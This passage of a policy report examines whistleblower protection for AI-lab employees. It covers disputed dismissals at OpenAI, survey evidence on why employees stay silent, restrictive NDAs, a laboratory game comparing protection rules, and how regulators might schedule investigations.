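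If she could show a protected disclosure, the timing would probably be enough to satisfy the first step. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections, which is inside California's 90-day window. OpenAI would then have to show that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone.

The date of that complaint would matter a great deal. If the colleague complained before she objected to adult mode, it would be hard to see the complaint as a response to her objections. A later complaint could still be honest, but the court would look closely at who encouraged it. It would also want to know what the investigators found, whether the people who dismissed her were the ones pushing for the launch, and how OpenAI treated other executives who faced similar complaints. None of this is public. An employer can't ignore a credible discrimination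 complaint just because its subject has also raised a safety concern, so the case can't be decided from the timing alone.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The better documented case is also more complicated, because the three people dismissed describe different reasons for it. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. News of their dismissal broke on October 1, 2026, a week before they published a letter about it. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

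Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni recalls being told in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang's account, in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), is that she once had access to an executive's email inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

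OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including the recommendation to keep working with outside evaluators.

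More details came out later in October. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected a leak of model designs. The researchers deny wrongdoing. OpenAI had some reason to worry about security, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

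Korbak's account, if true, would give him unusually direct evidence of why OpenAI dismissed him. But if the reason was what he told METR, the law may not protect that disclosure, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists an outside evaluator as a recipient. He could argue that talking to METR was a form of internal reporting, since METR was doing the company's own investigation at its request. That argument is sensible, but the statutes refer to people with authority over the employee and to other employees, and METR's staff are neither.

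A safer claim would be based on something one of the three reported to a manager or the company's safety leadership, such as a specific breach of OpenAI's published safety framework. In their letter, they mention concerns about preserving the ability to monitor advanced models, but recommending in general that it be preserved isn't reporting a violation. If they had reported a violation internally after about July 3, the dismissal would fall within California's 90-day window. That period includes nearly all of the public aftermath of the break-in.

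OpenAI's defence would then need separate evidence for each of them. For Wang, the company would have to show what she did with the inbox and whether it normally dismisses people for opening accounts they should no longer have access to. Leftover access is common in large companies, so there should be other employees to compare her with. For Korbak and Balesni, OpenAI would have to distinguish the contact it had authorised from the contact it objects to. NPR notes that OpenAI had let researchers from both METR and Redwood examine internal records about the break-in, so the two men's contact with these organisations proves little by itself.

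Using disappearing messages for work could itself break a reasonable policy, and a company that can't see what its staff sent to an outsider has grounds for distrust. But if no one can recover the messages, OpenAI may struggle to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they contained model designs. It would have a stronger case if it relied on the use of disappearing messages as the offence, provided that it had dismissed, or would dismiss, other employees for the same thing.

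The company's explanations have also varied. Korbak says he was told the reason was METR, while OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to *Fortune*, according to Forlini. Courts often treat shifting explanations as a sign of pretext. The difference may be innocent. A company facing possible lawsuits has good reason to say little in public about individual employees, and the exit calls may have covered only part of what OpenAI had found. Written reasons given at the time would have made either side's case easier to judge.

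On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups, and requested answers by November 13. OpenAI could refuse to answer because the letter wasn't a subpoena, but a court would ask much the same questions. According to Constantin, the letter also mentions two other employees who had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

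Neither Beiermeister nor any of the three researchers is publicly known to have filed a retaliation claim. Californians generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5, so all four could still sue. If their contracts require private arbitration for such disputes, the public might never see the evidence.

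## Why people stay silent

Retaliation cases come only from people who reported something. Other employees see a danger and tell nobody, some because they fear punishment or doubt whether the law protects them. Silence for these reasons is called a *chilling effect*, and it is hard to measure because a danger that nobody reports leaves no record. If California's attorney general receives five reports from AI labs in a year, staff may have seen five dangers or fifty.

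Researchers can study silence in two main ways. They can ask people whether they have seen wrongdoing and kept quiet, though this misses anyone who didn't recognise what they saw as wrongdoing. They can also compare how much people report before and after a change in the law.

### Four causes of silence

Suppose the evaluator from the invented case tells no one outside the company about the four escapes. She might have read SB 53 and concluded, correctly, that her evidence doesn't meet its danger threshold. In that case, a looser threshold would help her.

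An employee may also stay silent because she can't tell that the law protects her. No court has decided how large a risk must be to count as "material" under SB 53. The AWPA would create similar uncertainty by protecting reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call that wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and expect courts to take years to settle its meaning. Clearer wording would help such an employee even if the threshold stayed the same.

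She might instead be confident about the law but expect the company to dismiss her anyway, and not want to spend a decade in court as Trevor Murray did. In that case, she needs faster and stronger remedies. Or she might expect the attorney general's office to file her letter and do nothing, in which case changing the thresholds would make little difference. The danger stays hidden in this last case too, though her silence isn't strictly a chilling effect because she isn't afraid.

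These causes also interact. An employee may think a 10% risk of losing her job is worth taking if her report would stop a dangerous release, but not if nobody will read it.

### What silent witnesses say

The Merit Systems Protection Board has asked federal employees who saw illegal or wasteful activity why they didn't report it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the Board's 1983 results in *Determining Whether Reprisal Occurred Remains Difficult* (1992). The Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) gives the 1992 results. The polling company Gallup has asked employees more generally a similar question.

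| Survey | Thought nothing would be done | Feared retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, 1983 | 53% | 37% |
| Federal employees, 1992 | 59% | 33% |
| Gallup | 22% | 20% |

In all three surveys, more people said they stayed silent because speaking up would be futile than because they were afraid, though the gap in Gallup's was tiny. *Whistling While They Work*, a large study of Australian public servants in the 2000s, and surveys by Britain's Institute of Business Ethics also found these two reasons among the most common.

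Fear looks more important when researchers ask about reporting misconduct in the future. The law firm Outten & Golden, which represents employees, quotes a survey in which 59% of people who said they would not report misconduct cited fear of retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) draws on more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 62% of employees saw at least one risk of personal harm in reporting misconduct, and 24% did not trust that their report would stay confidential.

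In the same survey, 61% of witnesses reported misconduct in workplaces with a weak "speak-up culture", compared with 82% where the culture was strong. The Initiative measures culture partly by asking whether employees fear retaliation, so higher reporting in "strong" cultures is unsurprising and the gap is less informative than it looks.

All these surveys depend on people knowing and admitting their own motives. They may understate fear, because it is easier to tell a pollster "Nothing would have been done" than "I was afraid".

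### Doubts about proof

The best evidence about thresholds comes from the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), which draws on its 2010 survey of federal employees. The Board asked them to imagine seeing wrongdoing or a safety danger the next day, and to say what would affect their decision to report it. These shares said that a concern would matter to at least some extent:

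| Concern | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Whether they had sufficient proof | 74% |
| Whether the event would count as wrongdoing or a danger | 58% |
| Whether it was serious enough | 58% |
| That nothing would be done to stop it | 54% |
| That they would be suspended, demoted or fired | 37% |

The top three concerns resemble the belief standard and the danger threshold. Twice as many employees worried about proof as about losing their jobs. The Board pointed out that federal law required only a reasonable conclusion, so many of these employees were apparently holding themselves to a stricter standard than the law did.

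This does not show that a looser legal standard would produce more reports. An employee may want proof because her manager will ignore her without it, or because she would hate to accuse a colleague wrongly, and neither reason depends on what the law requires. The employees were also predicting their own behaviour, and most had not recently seen any wrongdoing.

The Board concluded that employees cared less about personal consequences than about whether someone would act on the report, but one of the figures behind that conclusion looks wrong. The Board's chart shows 62% of employees saying that protection from reprisal would be important in encouraging them to report. In the appendix, the detailed answers to that question add up to only 77%, while those for the other questions add up to about 100%. The appendix lists 2.5% as answering "somewhat important". If a digit is missing and the true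 figure is about 25.6%, as seems likely, then 85% of employees considered protection important, close to the 90% who wanted to know that someone would correct the problem.

Many employees also did not know the law. GAO told Congress in 1993 that 76% of federal employees surveyed in 1992 did not know their whistleblower rights. By 2010, 55% agreed that their agency had taught them about these rights. Among those employees, 74% thought the protections were adequate, compared with 14% of those whose agency had not taught them. Agencies that train their staff well may also treat whistleblowers better, so training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, which is an easy way to help people who would otherwise assume they need proof.

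### Reporting before and after the law changed

Among federal employees who saw illegal or wasteful activity, the share who reported it rose from 30% in 1983 to 50% in 1992. Congress passed the Whistleblower Protection Act in 1989, but the timing alone doesn't show that the Act caused the increase.

There are several reasons to doubt this. On paper, the 1989 Act made reprisal easier to prove, as GAO explained at the time, but it didn't loosen the belief standard. GAO found that in practice employees had as much trouble proving reprisal as before. Most didn't know their rights, and agencies had been encouraging staff to point out problems for other reasons. The increase is also smaller when measured against the whole workforce. Fewer employees said they had seen wrongdoing in 1992 (18%, down from 23%), so the share of all employees who had seen and reported something rose only from about 7%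 to 9%.

No study of real workplaces isolates how much more employees report when a legislature relaxes the belief standard, for example by replacing "would believe" with "could believe", or reasonable belief with good faith. Mechtenberg and colleagues did find that legal protection led to more reporting, but in a laboratory.

Governments have changed belief standards several times, but usually along with other rules. When New York stopped requiring an actual violation in 2022, it also extended the law to contractors and loosened the danger threshold. Britain removed its good-faith test in 2013 but added a public-interest test. The Federal Circuit's demand for "irrefragable proof" would have been a better test of how belief standards affect reporting, because it concerned belief alone and lasted only from 1999 to 2004. But the two surveys the Merit Systems Protection Board compares date from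 1992 and 2010, so neither was taken while that standard applied.

### Agreements that deter people without binding them

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise to keep an employer's information confidential, and a non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the employer. Companies have good reasons to use NDAs. An AI lab that let its staff publish training methods, for example, would soon lose its advantage over competitors. But a broadly worded agreement can appear to forbid reporting to a regulator, even though a court would probably refuse to enforce it that way.

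GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) explains why such an agreement still keeps employees silent. They may not know that it is unenforceable. Finding out means paying a lawyer, and an employee whose lawyer reassures her may still fear an expensive lawsuit that she would eventually win. If the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that her company will sue, and that defending herself would cost $300,000, her expected cost is $15,000 even if she is certain to win.

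GAO interviewed six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers, and most said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs can discourage disclosures. Several of the six campaign for whistleblowers, and GAO did not survey employees, so this is informed opinion rather than a measurement.

Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, told GAO that some potential witnesses have refused to cooperate, or have limited what they said, because of an NDA. Others cooperated only after telling the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers. The FTC could investigate an AI company that lied to the public about its safety testing, but it has no power to protect employees from retaliation for reporting the lie.

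### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. According to Sayidali and colleagues, his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million of vested equity, which is company shares or similar rights that an employee has already earned. OpenAI was in effect asking departing staff to promise silence in order to keep their own pay, and the agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed.

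After journalists reported this in May 2024, OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

If that is right, no one lost any equity, and a survey of retaliation would have found no cases. The threat could still have deterred everyone who signed from speaking. A former employee with $2 million of equity who saw only a 10% chance of losing it would have faced an expected loss of $200,000 for criticising the company once. The public learned about Kokotajlo because he refused to sign, but nobody knows how many of those who signed had something to report.

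A looser belief standard would not have helped him. He wanted to be free to speak publicly about risks that mostly involved no illegal conduct, and neither SB 53 nor the AWPA protects disclosures to the public. His case better supports restricting the agreements themselves.

### Penalising the agreement

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalise a company for the wording of a contract even if it has not found an employee whom the contract silenced.

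The SEC brought 32 cases over attempts to impede whistleblowers' reports between the start of its whistleblower programme in 2011 and November 2024, according to GAO. Eleven of them came in fiscal year 2024, a record. The largest penalty was $18 million, in a case about agreements that a bank's brokerage arm had made with clients rather than staff. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements broke its rule against impeding reports. The rule covers only communications with the SEC about securities violations, so an NDA could comply with it and still discourage an engineer from telling California's attorney general about a dangerous model.

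The AWPA would prevent companies from using an NDA against someone who had made a protected disclosure, but would not penalise companies for writing the NDA. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a clause like Rule 21F-17, covering any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict protected reports. SB 53 already bans contracts that *prevent* a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, but a company could argue that a vague contract merely discourages one.

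Some evidence suggests that restricting NDAs leads more people to speak. From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped companies from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) studied what workers then wrote about their employers on the review website Glassdoor. In a 2022 version of the study, Sockin and colleagues found that average ratings fell by about 5%, reviews contained more negative information, and complaints to federal agencies rose. Reviewers with something negative to write also became less likely to conceal details about themselves, which suggests they were less afraid.

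Two related studies found that restricting NDAs had effects beyond Glassdoor. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) reports that companies affected by such laws received more news coverage, and more negative coverage. Share prices also reacted more strongly to the articles, so investors were probably learning something new. *Building Human Capital*, a paper on workplace transparency, cites research by Cheng and colleagues (2025) which found that restricting NDAs substantially increased safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

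These results are more persuasive than the federal surveys because they compare what people did in places with and without the change. They still don't isolate the effect of NDAs, because the three states also strengthened protection against retaliation. The laws also mainly concerned harassment and other unlawful treatment of workers. An employee whose manager harassed her knows it from experience, so the effect on uncertain warnings about AI models could be smaller.

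### Shares and visas

An employee of Alphabet or Microsoft can sell her vested shares on the stock market. An employee of a private AI lab may have to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale in which the company lets staff sell shares to investors. A lab that controls the sale could exclude a critic without cancelling any of her shares.

If a whistleblower loses equity, courts often treat its value as speculative, and a California court recently held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues therefore suggest naming equity in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act's definition of back pay. This would most help senior staff, who tend to hold the most equity and know the most about a lab's decisions.

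Company shares can also turn colleagues against a whistleblower, because everyone on her team loses money if a delayed launch lowers the company's value. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment suggesting that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward.

Foreign staff face a different pressure because many work on visas, such as the H-1B, that depend on an employer's sponsorship. A worker who loses an H-1B job usually has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country, and she may lose years of progress towards permanent residency. Under the AWPA, she could have to wait 180 days for the Labor Department before going to court, so even with a strong case she could have to leave the United States four months before she could sue.

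Gitau and colleagues propose letting workers on such visas stay and work for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending, if they have credible evidence of retaliation. This would give someone about to lose her visa a reason to file a weak complaint, so the effect of the proposal would depend heavily on how strictly officials interpreted "credible". No one has published how many lab employees hold these visas, or how many have kept quiet because of them.

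### When labs restrict the evidence

A very loose threshold could also keep more people silent. If the law protected almost any report, a lab might let fewer people read test results, hold sensitive discussions by phone, or tell staff not to write down their worries. Fewer employees would then know anything worth reporting, even though more would be free to report.

A small calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose that 40 people can see a worrying test result, and that under a strict law each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 55%:

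1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55

If a looser law raised each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance that at least one person reports would rise to 87%. But if the lab responded by letting only 10 people see the result, that chance would fall to 40%, lower than under the strict law. With these invented numbers, the looser law makes a report less likely if the lab cuts access to 15 people or fewer.

Nobody has shown that AI labs behave this way in response to whistleblower laws. The closest discussion is by Homewood and colleagues, who consider what would happen if outsiders reviewed whether labs follow their safety frameworks. They warn that employees might withhold information from reviewers because they are afraid, think speaking up is futile, or worry about confidentiality agreements. They also note that a review could help prove negligence in court if it showed that a company knew about a potential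 harm and didn't respond properly. These points apply to whistleblower laws only by analogy, since they concern reviewers and lawsuits rather than the standard a whistleblower's belief must meet.

There is better evidence that legal risk in general makes technology companies careful about records. In the federal antitrust case against Google, the judge's 2024 ruling criticised the company for training employees to avoid creating documents that could be used against it, and for not preserving their chat messages. But Google was worried about antitrust enforcement, and AI labs face similar risks from lawsuits and regulators regardless of whistleblower law. Labs also restrict access to information to protect their secrets, so even a clear fall in access after a new whistleblower law would be hard to attribute to that law.

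Labs may have a stronger incentive to withhold logs from employees under a strict belief standard than under a good-faith one. If employees need something close to proof, a lab can leave them unprotected by withholding the logs. Under a good-faith standard, employees stay protected without the logs, and they are more likely to report something that the logs would have explained.

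## What raising or lowering the bar does to reporting and investigation

A legislature that lowers the bar for protection should expect more true reports from people who would otherwise have kept quiet, but also more unfounded ones, whether mistaken or knowingly false. True reports do little good unless investigators check them, and investigators who keep finding nothing may start to ignore whistleblowers. A company that expects this has less reason to behave well, so a looser rule could increase whistleblowing without reducing wrongdoing.

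The effect of changing the evidence requirement on reporting is hard to observe in real workplaces. If the number of reports stays the same after a reform, the reform may have encouraged nobody, or it may have made employees so willing to report that companies misbehave less and there is less to report. In a laboratory game, researchers know who misbehaved and can tell these two outcomes apart. Mechtenberg and colleagues designed such a game to compare protection rules of different strictness.

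### A game for four players

The 600 players were nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. A session had 30 rounds, and in each round the computer sorted players into new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who made no decisions. A round had four steps:

1. The employer learned whether the employee was productive or unproductive, which were equally likely, and chose whether to misbehave. Misbehaving earned the employer 50 points and cost the bystander 70.
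2. The employee chose whether to report if the employer had misbehaved, and whether to report if the employer had not.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and chose whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth. A guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points, and the bystander's loss fell to 50.
4. The employer could dismiss the employee, unless the rules protected the employee's job. Dismissed employees earned nothing that round instead of a wage of 40.

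A productive employee earned the employer 80 points, an unproductive one 30, and a replacement 70. Employers therefore had a financial reason to dismiss unproductive employees and keep productive ones, whatever the employees had reported. The points were worth money, and players took home 21 euros on average.

Each player took part under only one rule. The four main rules were no protection, protection for anyone who reported, protection only if the prosecutor investigated, and protection only if the investigation verified misbehaviour.

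The researchers predicted how self-interested players with some moral feelings would behave. Without protection, nobody would make an unfounded report, but some productive employees would keep quiet about real misbehaviour. If reporting alone earned protection, employees would report all misbehaviour, and unproductive ones would also report innocent employers to save their jobs. Employers with productive employees would misbehave less because they would expect to be reported. Protecting employees only if their report led to an investigation would have the same effect, since the model's prosecutors investigate every report. Protecting them only if the investigation verified misbehaviour would eliminate unfounded reports and deter misbehaviour best.

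### What the players did

The 2018 revision of the paper gives these average rates:

| | No protection | Protection on reporting | Protection if investigated | Protection only if verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| Productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who made unfounded reports | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
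| Productive employees who made unfounded reports | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| Prosecutors who investigated after a report | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |
| Employers who misbehaved with an unproductive employee | 38% | 39% | 31% | 20% |
| Employers who misbehaved with a productive employee | 42% | 56% | 56% | 46% |

When employees had no protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported them, compared with 1% of those who didn't, even though employers lost points by dismissing a productive employee. Protection made both productive and unproductive employees more willing to report real misbehaviour, but it also more than tripled the rate of unfounded reports from unproductive employees.

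The productive employees surprised the researchers by reporting innocent employers 38% of the time, even though they had almost no risk of dismissal if they stayed silent. Of the 44 people who played this role with an innocent employer, 16 never made an unfounded report and 10 always did. Those ten were more risk-averse on average, so they may have treated a report as free insurance.

Misbehaviour did not fall when reporting alone earned protection. It appeared to rise among employers with productive employees, but that difference could be due to chance. Under the strictest rule, unfounded reports fell to about the level seen without protection, and true reports stayed high. Employers with unproductive employees also misbehaved about half as often under this rule as when reporting alone earned protection. The strictest rule's advantage over no protection was not statistically significant.

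### When a report is worth investigating

A prosecutor lost 20 points by investigating an innocent employer and nothing by leaving one alone. With a guilty employer, the prosecutor lost 10 points by investigating and 20 by doing nothing. If *q* is the chance that the employer is guilty, investigating pays when:

−10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) > −20*q*, which means *q* > 2/3

Without protection, 71% of reports were true, just enough to make investigating worthwhile. When whistleblowers were protected as soon as they reported, only 58% of reports were true. A purely selfish prosecutor who knew these figures would have investigated every report in the first case and none in the second.

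The students seem to have learned some of this as they played. Under protection on reporting, prosecutors investigated 73% of reports in the first ten rounds, 65% in the next ten and 57% in the last ten. Over the same period, unproductive employees' rate of unfounded reports rose from 77% to 90%. Some prosecutors kept investigating because they cared about the bystander. Those who shared money equally with a stranger in a separate game were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than those who kept it all.

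Multiplying the average rates gives a rough chance that misbehaviour came to light. For an employer with an unproductive employee under protection on reporting, it was about 64%. That includes the few cases with no report, 18% of which prosecutors investigated anyway:

0.97 × 0.65 + 0.03 × 0.18 ≈ 0.64

The same calculation gives about 75% with no protection and 74% under the strictest rule, so the strictest rule made misbehaviour no more likely to come to light than no protection did.

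The lower rate of misbehaviour under that rule probably has another cause. The rule in effect added a second penalty, because an employer who misbehaved and got caught had to keep an unproductive employee, while an honest employer could hire a replacement who produced 40 points more. A real company deciding whether to hide a dangerous test result would rarely consider which employees it might then be unable to dismiss.

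### From the 2017 draft to the published paper

An early draft, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), took a firmer position, calling the unfounded reports "fraudulent claims" and concluding that stricter requirements led to better reporting and deterrence. It presented this conclusion as a challenge to the G20 and other international bodies, which recommend easy access to protection.

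The 2018 revision kept the main results but used the milder term "non-meritorious claims". It also stated that the strictest rule was a benchmark, not a policy recommendation, because real investigations are slow and error-prone. It mentioned a German geriatric nurse who lost her job after correctly reporting her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal, and she won only at the European Court of Human Rights.

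The researchers also tested a version of the strictest rule in which investigations missed 30% of misbehaviour. True reports fell slightly, possibly by chance, but misbehaviour rose from 20% to 32% among employers with unproductive employees and from 46% to 65% among other employers. Making protection depend on proof deters misbehaviour much less when investigators often fail to find that proof.

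In the abstract of their 2020 article, Mechtenberg and colleagues reported that protection increased reporting but did not improve detection or deterrence as predicted, mainly because prosecutors were less inclined to investigate. They did not recommend stricter rules there.

### What the game leaves out

Employees in the game always knew whether their employer had misbehaved. Anyone who made an unfounded report therefore knew it was unfounded, and even a good-faith standard would not protect such a person in real life. The players may not have felt that they were lying, though, because the instructions described reporting as asking the prosecutor to investigate. The game had no test of reasonableness, and all reports looked the same, whereas a real investigator can read the report, ask for the logs and call the sender.

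"Protection on reporting" is therefore looser than any of the usual belief standards, while the strictest rule resembles New York's old requirement of an actual violation. The experiment doesn't test the standards in between, such as reasonable belief, which legislatures are choosing among for AI.

The game's employees were also certain, which matters even more. An honest employee in the game only had to hope that the prosecutor would investigate. The evaluator in the invented case thinks there is a 13.5% chance that the fix has failed. If the law protected her only when an investigation verified the fault, and the regulator ran another 50 tests, she would have about a 9% chance of protection (0.135 × 0.64). The high rate of true reports under the strictest rule therefore doesn't show how many uncertain employees would still speak up.

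The mix of players also affected the results. Half the employees were unproductive, and the employer would almost certainly dismiss them if allowed to. If only one in 20 had been unproductive and everyone had otherwise behaved the same, about 73% of reports under protection on reporting would have been true. That is above the two-thirds needed to make investigating worthwhile, so the looser rule might not have discouraged prosecutors at all. But nearly half of employers in the game misbehaved. If only one in 20 had, most reports would have been unfounded with or without protection.

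Finally, the prosecutors were students who lost a little money whenever they investigated an innocent employer. Professional investigators earn the same salary whether or not the employer is innocent, and they may worry more about missing a disaster than about wasting a week. They may also have a backlog of cases, which the students did not have.

A separate laboratory experiment removed the prosecutor's choice, so every report triggered an investigation. Protection again led to more false reports as well as more honest ones, but this time misconduct fell. This supports the idea that investigators' responses matter most. Stronger protection also seemed to reduce productive cooperation between managers and employees, a harm that changing investigators' behaviour would not remove.

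### Why investigators should not be too predictable

The students ignored some reports because they doubted them. An authority may also have a reason to ignore some reports it believes, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, nobody can verify a potential whistleblower's reports, and the potential wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against the whistleblower if the authority steps in.

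If the evaluator is the only person outside management who knows about the four escapes, and inspectors visit the company only if she reports them, a visit proves that she reported. The company can therefore threaten in advance to end her career if inspectors appear. If she believes the threat, she keeps quiet, the inspectors stay away, and the company never has to carry it out. The authority has made it easy for the company to silence her by acting on every report and doing nothing without one.

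The solution is to make a visit less informative. Suppose the authority inspects 80% of companies after a report and 20% of companies without one, and the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that she has reported it. When inspectors arrive, the company should raise that chance to only about 31%:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

The threat also becomes less effective because inspectors might come even if she says nothing, so silence no longer guarantees her safety. Reporting raises the chance of a visit by 60 percentage points instead of 100.

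The drawback is that the authority ignores one report in five, which could be disastrous if an ignored report concerns a model due for release in nine days. In this example, the authority could avoid that by inspecting after every report and also inspecting 40% of companies with no report against them. A report would still raise the chance of an inspection by 60 percentage points. This requires more inspectors, but there are few frontier AI companies, so regular unannounced inspections of all of them would be more practical than in most industries.

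Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that an authority can use unverifiable reports to judge how well its policy is working, if it accounts for how the policy changes what people report. If reports fall after the authority becomes more responsive to them, companies might be behaving better, or they might be making more effective threats.

A good retaliation law reduces the need for unpredictable inspections but doesn't remove it, because a company that is fairly sure which employee reported it can wait, collect examples of her late work and dismiss her the next year. If the company were only 31% sure, it would probably punish the wrong person if it retaliated.

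### How the best response depends on motives

Heyes and Kapur, in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, examine how often a regulator should follow up tip-offs and how harshly it should punish the wrongdoers it catches. The answer depends on why people report. They find that the best policy generally doesn't impose the maximum penalty or routinely pursue every complaint, even if pursuing a complaint costs nothing.

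Even when checking is free, a regulator may do better not to check every report, because employees can anticipate its response. A policy of pursuing everything affects who reports and what they report. The model includes employees who want to clear their conscience, who care about the public's welfare, or who are angry with their employer. Examples of three invented evaluators show how these motives can matter.

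An evaluator with a guilty conscience mainly wants to have told someone. She might report even if the regulator follows up on only half of all tips, so the regulator could choose which tips to investigate without deterring her.

An employee who cares about public welfare asks whether reporting will do more good than harm. If she thinks there is a 13.5% chance that something is wrong, she may not report her concern to a regulator known to halt releases for months after any complaint. She would be more willing to report it to a regulator that starts by asking for the logs.

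An evaluator who is angry at her employer and wants it to suffer will find reporting more attractive if the regulator is certain to pursue her report and the penalties are heavy. She may report a fault she knows is trivial. Even if the investigation is free for the regulator, the company has to pay lawyers and take engineers off other work. A regulator who expected mostly reports like hers would want to see some evidence before opening a full investigation.

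A regulator needs to know which motive for whistleblowing is most common before it designs its policy around one. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research by James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz, who analysed survey answers from more than 42,000 U.S. federal employees. Moral concerns predicted whistleblowing better than employees' feelings about their employer, fear of reprisal, or satisfaction with recognition and rewards. If lab staff are similar, the risk of reports from disgruntled employees is a weak reason to set a high bar for evidence. But morally serious researchers can disagree about whether slowing a lab down helps the public, and they may report for reasons that have little to do with the fault they report.

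### A hundred hazards

An invented example shows how the effect of each rule depends on the number of investigations. In the example, AI companies have 100 hidden hazards. Under a loose rule, employees send 80 true reports and 320 unfounded ones. Under a strict rule, they send 40 of each. The authority picks reports at random, and an investigation always reveals whether a report is true.

With 100 investigations, the authority can check only a quarter of the 400 reports it receives under the loose rule. One report in five is true, so the authority finds about 20 hazards. Under the strict rule, it receives half as many true reports, but it can check all 80 reports and find 40 hazards, with 20 investigations left over.

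| Investigations | Hazards found, loose rule | Hazards found, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 25 |
| 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 200 | 40 | 40 |
| 400 | 80 | 40 |

The authority finds as many hazards under the loose rule as under the strict one if it can run 200 investigations, and twice as many if it can run 400. Under the strict rule, it can never find more than 40, however many investigators it hires, because employees never report the other 60.

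In this example, the choice of rule also affects deterrence. With 100 investigations, a company that hides a hazard has a 20% chance of being caught under the loose rule and a 40% chance under the strict one. If hiding the hazard is worth $10 million and the penalty is $40 million, the expected penalty is $8 million under the loose rule and $16 million under the strict one, so hiding it is profitable only under the loose rule. The difference would hardly matter with penalties like SB 53's, which are capped at $1 million per violation, because doubling the chance of being caught would raise the expected fine by at most $200,000.

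A shortage of investigators could reduce the share of reports that are true over time. Heese, Krishnan and Ramasubramanian found that whistleblowers were more likely to take corporate fraud cases to courts where the Justice Department was more willing to intervene. Employees who see the authority checking only a quarter of reports may likewise stop sending them. But someone who reports to avoid dismissal benefits from protection even if nobody reads the report. If half of the 80 employees with true reports stopped reporting and all 320 unfounded reports kept coming, only one report in nine would be true, and 100 investigations would find about 11 hazards.

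Frontier AI companies are small enough that this shortage is avoidable. If their staff reported to the authorities at rates similar to those of federal employees, they would send between a dozen and 130 reports a year, and an authority with enough specialists could check every one. Without those specialists, a law with a loose threshold could produce a backlog in its first year. A legislature that wants such a law should therefore fund the investigators in the same bill.

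### Choosing which reports to check

The authority does not have to pick reports at random. If choosing more carefully meant that 40% of its 100 investigations under the loose rule found a hazard, instead of 20%, it would find 40 hazards, as many as under the strict rule, without more investigators.

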